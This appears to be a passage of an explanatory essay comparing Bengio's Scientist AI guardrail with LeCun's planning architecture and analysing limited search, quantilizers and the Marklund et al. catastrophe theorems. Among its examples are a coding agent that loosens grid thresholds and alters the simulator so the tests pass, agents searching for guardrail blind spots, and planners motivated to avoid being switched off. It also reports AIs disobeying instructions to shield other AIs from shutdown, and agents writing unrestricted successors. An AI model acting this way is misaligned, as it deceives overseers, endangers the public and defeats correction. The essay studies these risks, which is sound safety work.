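Bengio and colleagues warn that a policy optimized against an overconfident world model can discover "false treasures" that exist only in the model, much like the PointMaze plans that worked only in the planner's predictions. Weighing several theories by their probability addresses this problem. Suppose three theories fit the data, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The first two put an action's chance of injuring someone at 0.1%, and the third puts it at 20%. A planner that relies only on the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1%. The weighted average is 2.1%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action.

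The paper does not reject every agent. It lists ways to make agents less dangerous, such as restricting their knowledge to one field, giving them fewer possible actions, or letting them plan only a short way ahead. It also says that "an agent does not need to find the best plan", because several plans will be good enough. In LeCun's 2023 slides, by contrast, the planner's job is to find "optimal action sequences".

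### Does more computation make a predictor safer?

Bengio and colleagues argue that more computation makes agents riskier, because more dangerous plans require more of it, but would make Scientist AI safer and more accurate. They reason that the predictor's training objective has a single best solution, the correct probability given the data and the system's prior assumptions, and that more computation should bring the network closer to it.

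Best-of-n has no such fixed target, because the distribution it samples from shifts towards the top of the ranking as n grows. In the example with three theories, extra computation should bring the predictor's weights closer to 60%, 30% and 10%. Searching harder for the single most probable theory would instead select the first one more reliably and discard the other two.

Most of this argument concerns computation during training, such as a larger network and more synthetic examples. The guarantee holds only in the limit, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that with finite resources the network may miss a good theory altogether. If the missing theory is the one that predicts harm, the guardrail will give a wrong estimate with high confidence.

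They also propose that the system use extra computation at inference time to generate explanations and arguments before giving a probability. They compare this to AlphaGo's tree search and to the written reasoning of recent models. One version would look for short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of the answer. The convergence argument offers less protection here, since a misleading explanation can reduce uncertainty as much as a true one. A system that wrote 1,000 explanations and kept the one that most reduced its uncertainty would be using best-of-n selection to maximize its own confidence.

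Bengio and colleagues plan to use networks that sample explanations with probability proportional to a score, rather than always choosing the highest-scoring one. They note that a change of settings can turn these networks into approximate optimizers. Whether extra computation at inference makes the predictor safer therefore depends on whether the operator uses it to sample or to optimize.

### An agent built from the predictor

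In a 2026 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the next step after the guardrail is an agent. It would use its predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose what to do based on those estimates. This looks much more like LeCun's design, because both use a learned model to evaluate actions against a task objective and a safety objective together.

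The guardrail also brings back the problem of search, because an agent can search for its mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 1,000, an agent that proposes 1,000 different harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Bengio accepts that if someone trains an agent to defeat the guardrail, "there's always going to be a way to bypass whatever imperfect guardrail". The proposed answer is to train the agent and the guardrail as one network, so that the agent is not "over-optimised in places where the guardrail is uncertain".

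The predictor would also give a range around each estimate. Suppose the highest acceptable risk of harm is 1%. Action A has an estimated risk of 0.5%, with an upper end of 0.8%, and action B has an estimated risk of 0.2%, with an upper end of 5%. An agent that looks for the lowest estimate picks B, while one that requires the upper end to be below 1% can only pick A. Bengio's agent would therefore also have a limited search. As in pessimistic selection, the limit on the search depends on uncertainty rather than on the number of candidates. This works only if the predictor's ranges reflect its uncertainty about the unusual actions that a search is likely to find.

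Bengio says the mathematics makes it vanishingly unlikely that the system will achieve a harmful goal unless a randomly initialized network could achieve it by luck. The guarantee requires training from scratch under particular conditions, and fine-tuning an existing model would lose it. At the time of the interview, LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, was raising money for a proof of concept. The theory paper he promised in the interview was about the predictor, so the case for the agent was less developed.

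### A planner with a bounded search

A compromise would keep LeCun's world model, objectives and guardrails but limit the search. For example, a policy trained on the behaviour of competent human operators could propose 200 plans. The planner would simulate each one over a limited horizon, discard those that break a guardrail, and choose at random from the 20 best that remain. If fewer than 20 remained, it would do nothing.

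As with a quantilizer, the expected harm is then at most ten times (200/20) that of a single plan from the policy, provided that doing nothing is harmless. This limit holds even if the guardrail is badly wrong. Without the rule about doing nothing, a faulty guardrail could reject 199 safe plans and leave the planner with one dangerous plan, so the limit would rise to 200 times.

Limiting the horizon is harder in LeCun's design because he expects world models to have several levels. Lower levels make detailed short-term predictions, and higher levels drop detail to predict further ahead. If a step lasts one second at the lowest level and each level's steps are 60 times longer than those of the level below, ten steps cover ten seconds at the lowest level but 25 days at the fourth. A useful limit would have to restrict the time covered as well as the number of steps.

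Bengio and colleagues already recommend one part of this proposal, the short horizon, to reduce risk. How LeCun or Bengio would judge the whole proposal can only be inferred from their published positions.

Limiting the search would protect LeCun's planner against unanticipated errors in its guardrails or world model. But the planner would lose much of its ability to deal with new situations, which he values most. Records of what operators did are a poor guide to a situation none of them has met, so the policy would produce few trustworthy plans. Similarly, if one chemical compound in ten million has the desired property, a planner that looks at 200 will almost certainly miss it. A fixed cap would also bring back the fixed budget per problem that he criticizes in language models.

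For Bengio, the advantage of limited search is that companies could apply it to agents they are already building, before a full Scientist AI exists. The agents would be less likely to find the extreme plans that turn a small ambiguity in their instructions into a disaster. However, they would still have goals. In LeCun's architecture, damage to the agent counts as a cost, which gives the planner a direct reason to protect itself, and self-preservation is among the tendencies Bengio and colleagues fear most. Limiting the search makes it harder for the planner to find an elaborate way to avoid being switched off, but doesn't remove its reason to look for one.

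Bengio also thinks that some unwanted goals come from imitating people. In the interview, he mentions experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from being shut down. He finds this behavior hard to explain as reward hacking but easy to explain as a human habit learned from text. Limits on search keep an agent close to its base distribution, so they preserve any such habits it contains. Limiting search therefore addresses Bengio's worry about Goodhart's law but does little about his worry about hidden goals.

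### When a fixed objective ends in catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a theoretical paper, supports both the warning about strong optimization and the idea of limiting it. It studies objectives that score only outcomes and that the designer fixes in advance. In one example, a coding agent runs the software for an energy grid, and its objective rewards reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

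The paper calls an outcome catastrophic if the expected true reward falls below a threshold V, which lies between two baselines. The higher baseline is the expected true reward of the best policy someone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's wishes. Performance at this level is like that of an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm. The lower baseline is the expected true reward when a perfect planner pursues an arbitrary objective.

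The first theorem states that to stay above the threshold, the proxy reward must carry at least

D / p

bits of information about the true reward. Here p measures how attainable the easiest outcome is. It is the chance that an agent trying to bring about that exact outcome would succeed, averaged over the environments it might be in. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability b. To get b, take the lower baseline and add half the standard deviation of the true reward under the arbitrary objective.

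If V is 0.5 and b is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. The 100,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues collected carry at most 100,000 bits, since each is a choice between two answers. A reward model might still have enough information, because it usually starts from a language model whose training text also contains a lot of information about what people want.

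Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers. Describing a single outcome for the coding agent, meaning everything it will observe, might take terabytes, and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how much information it takes to pick out a safe outcome, which can be much less than it takes to describe one in full. For D to reach a terabyte with V at 0.5, b would have to be about 1 in 2^(16 trillion). Even a tiny spread in the true reward under arbitrary objectives would make b vastly larger. So the case for an impractically large requirement depends mainly on p.

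How small p is depends on an assumption about generalization. The first theorem treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about a nearly identical one. A second theorem relaxes this by sorting outcomes into groups. The true reward is the same throughout a group and independent between groups, and p now refers to the easiest group to reach. If "the grid runs normally" were such a group and a capable agent could nearly always reach it, p would be close to 1 and the theorem would require only about 2.3 bits.

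Marklund and colleagues argue that a group of outcomes is no easier to reach than a single outcome. Their argument assumes that the environment is deterministic and that all outcomes in a group are equally attainable, which may not hold for a broad group. But the outcomes in a broad group may also differ in true reward. For example, the group of outcomes in which a grid runs normally can include a grid with loosened thresholds, which runs normally until it blacks out. The disagreement is about whether broad categories can express people's wishes without containing hidden exceptions like this one.

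The theorem also assumes that whether an outcome is attainable is independent of whether it is good. This is doubtful, because people have built laws, safety equipment and institutions that make good outcomes easier to reach. The theorem's agent is also a perfect optimizer that knows its environment, so the result doesn't show how much search an imperfect planner can do before it becomes dangerous.

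These results apply more directly to LeCun's planner than to a chatbot, because the planner explicitly optimizes an objective at inference time and part of that objective is fixed. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether a trained model with frozen weights, which may have no explicit objective, is dangerous in the same way. Their theorem does not cover rules about the actions themselves, so some of LeCun's hard-coded behavioural constraints may fall outside it. As an alternative to limiting capability, Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective as the designer gives feedback, but this would be impossible for the most important part of the planner's objective, its immutable cost.

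### The right amount of pressure

The paper's third theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns limited optimization. The agent starts with a baseline of uninformed policies, all equally likely. It then multiplies each policy's probability by a factor proportional to e^(λ × expected proxy reward), the same rule as in soft best-of-n. The theorem is that however little information a proxy is allowed to carry about the true reward, some proxy and some λ let the agent do better than the baseline. The only condition is that the baseline policies sometimes differ in true value.

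As with soft best-of-n, a small λ helps if policies with a higher proxy reward tend to be truly better, even if that tendency is weak.

The paper's abstract says that limiting capabilities by the right amount "yields valuable outcomes", but the theorem guarantees only some improvement, which may be tiny. Suppose there are two baseline policies, worth 0.4 and 0.6, and the proxy identifies the better one 51% of the time. Choosing at random gives 0.5 on average, and following the proxy gives at most 0.502. The theorem also shows that a suitable proxy exists, but not that the designer's own proxy is suitable, and it gives no method for finding λ.

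Goldilocks' Law also uses a much weaker baseline than the trusted behaviour in the middle proposal, but the same reasoning works for any baseline, including a policy that imitates skilled operators. The law therefore supports the general idea that a little search against a roughly correct score can help, but it does not show that the best amount of search is enough to be useful.

### Google DeepMind's objection

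Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers limited optimization as a defence that could work even when overseers fail to notice bad behaviour in training. It judges that satisficers and quantilizers are not worth the significant loss in performance they would cause by restricting the agent's planning and execution uniformly.

The report does not measure how much limiting search worsens results. According to the report, most methods of this kind remain untested in frontier systems. The loss should vary greatly with the task. A cap of 16 candidates would have little effect on the tenant's letter, where good answers are common, but would make the one-in-ten-million compound very hard to find.

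DeepMind treats two other kinds of limit separately. One limits the agent's certainty, for instance by making it minimize its largest possible *regret*. Regret is how far a plan falls short of the best plan for the actual situation. Suppose a bold plan scores 10 if the world model is right and −20 if it is wrong, while a cautious plan scores 7 and 2 respectively. The bold plan's largest regret is 22 and the cautious plan's is 3, so the agent chooses the cautious plan. DeepMind says the purest versions of this approach would also have serious drawbacks, but it may be possible to improve on them considerably.

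The other is to limit the planning horizon in training, as MONA does, and use an overseer's approval to keep the agent capable of long-term planning. Farquhar and colleagues describe adjusting the horizon as a way to trade safety against performance, but add that the tradeoff is not always smooth. Suppose plan A earns 2, 0 and 5 over three steps and plan B earns 1, 3 and 0. An agent that looks one step ahead picks A and earns 7 in total, one that looks two steps ahead picks B and earns 4, and one that looks three steps ahead picks A again. Lengthening the horizon can therefore make an agent perform worse before it performs better, so a few tests at different horizons may mislead an operator about which one to use.

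One reply to DeepMind's objection is to limit search only where the stakes are high. A chemistry system could search millions of compounds in simulation without restriction, then work under tight limits when it orders materials or runs laboratory equipment. Search could also stay unlimited where success is checked by a sound verifier, such as a proof checker. This would avoid most of the drawbacks of limiting search everywhere. But it requires a classifier to identify high-stakes actions, and a planner searching for high scores may find dangerous actions that the classifier has marked as harmless. Bengio's predictor would be a natural choice for the classifier, though its mistakes would then affect where the limits apply.

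Another reply is to loosen the limits as the scorer improves. The bound on best-of-n from Huang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how fast. The bound is lowest at n = (2C/ε)^(2/3), where C is the coverage and ε is the scoring error. With C at 10, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the best number of candidates from about 160 to about 740, so a tenfold reduction in error justifies less than a fivefold increase in candidates. The operator would also have to measure the error again for each new model.

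DeepMind's report is more favourable to restricting what an agent may do. It describes "bounded autonomy", in which an AI system carries out well-defined tasks with limited resources. It argues that this gives up little value, because most of the problems people want AI to solve require expertise more than full independence. Bengio and colleagues similarly recommend narrowing what an agent can do. An operator could combine these restrictions with a fairly strong search, because a planner that can only fill in a form has fewer ways to cause harm than one that can spend money.

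### Pressure to search harder

Whoever runs the system can change even a well-chosen limit. Demski and Garrabrant describe the strength of a quantilizer as a knob that seems to improve performance as it raises the risk, "until (possibly sudden) failure". A company that tracked only the proxy reward would think that turning up the knob had improved its product, as would an operator who went from 16 candidates to 64 in the example of the three types of letter.

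Competition adds to this temptation. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio says that companies take risks they would otherwise avoid because a company that puts safety first could fall out of the race. When overoptimization gives customers worse answers, a company has a commercial reason to find the point where answers start to get worse and stop there. It has much less reason to stop if the harm falls on outsiders, or if the harm is severe but so rare that no company has seen it yet.

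Bengio hopes companies would willingly adopt a method that was safe and equally capable. He expects Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as current systems and thinks it might even be more capable, but nobody has trained one at that scale. Bounded search is at a disadvantage because, whenever the limit has any effect, it lowers the score that competitors can see. It is therefore more likely to last where regulation or an international agreement holds rivals to the same limit.

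The limit may also disappear when AI systems help build their successors. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds a new agent. A coding agent with a strict cap on search could write an unrestricted planner because that planner scored better on the tests. To prevent this, developers would have to make the search limit a requirement for every new system and check for it themselves.
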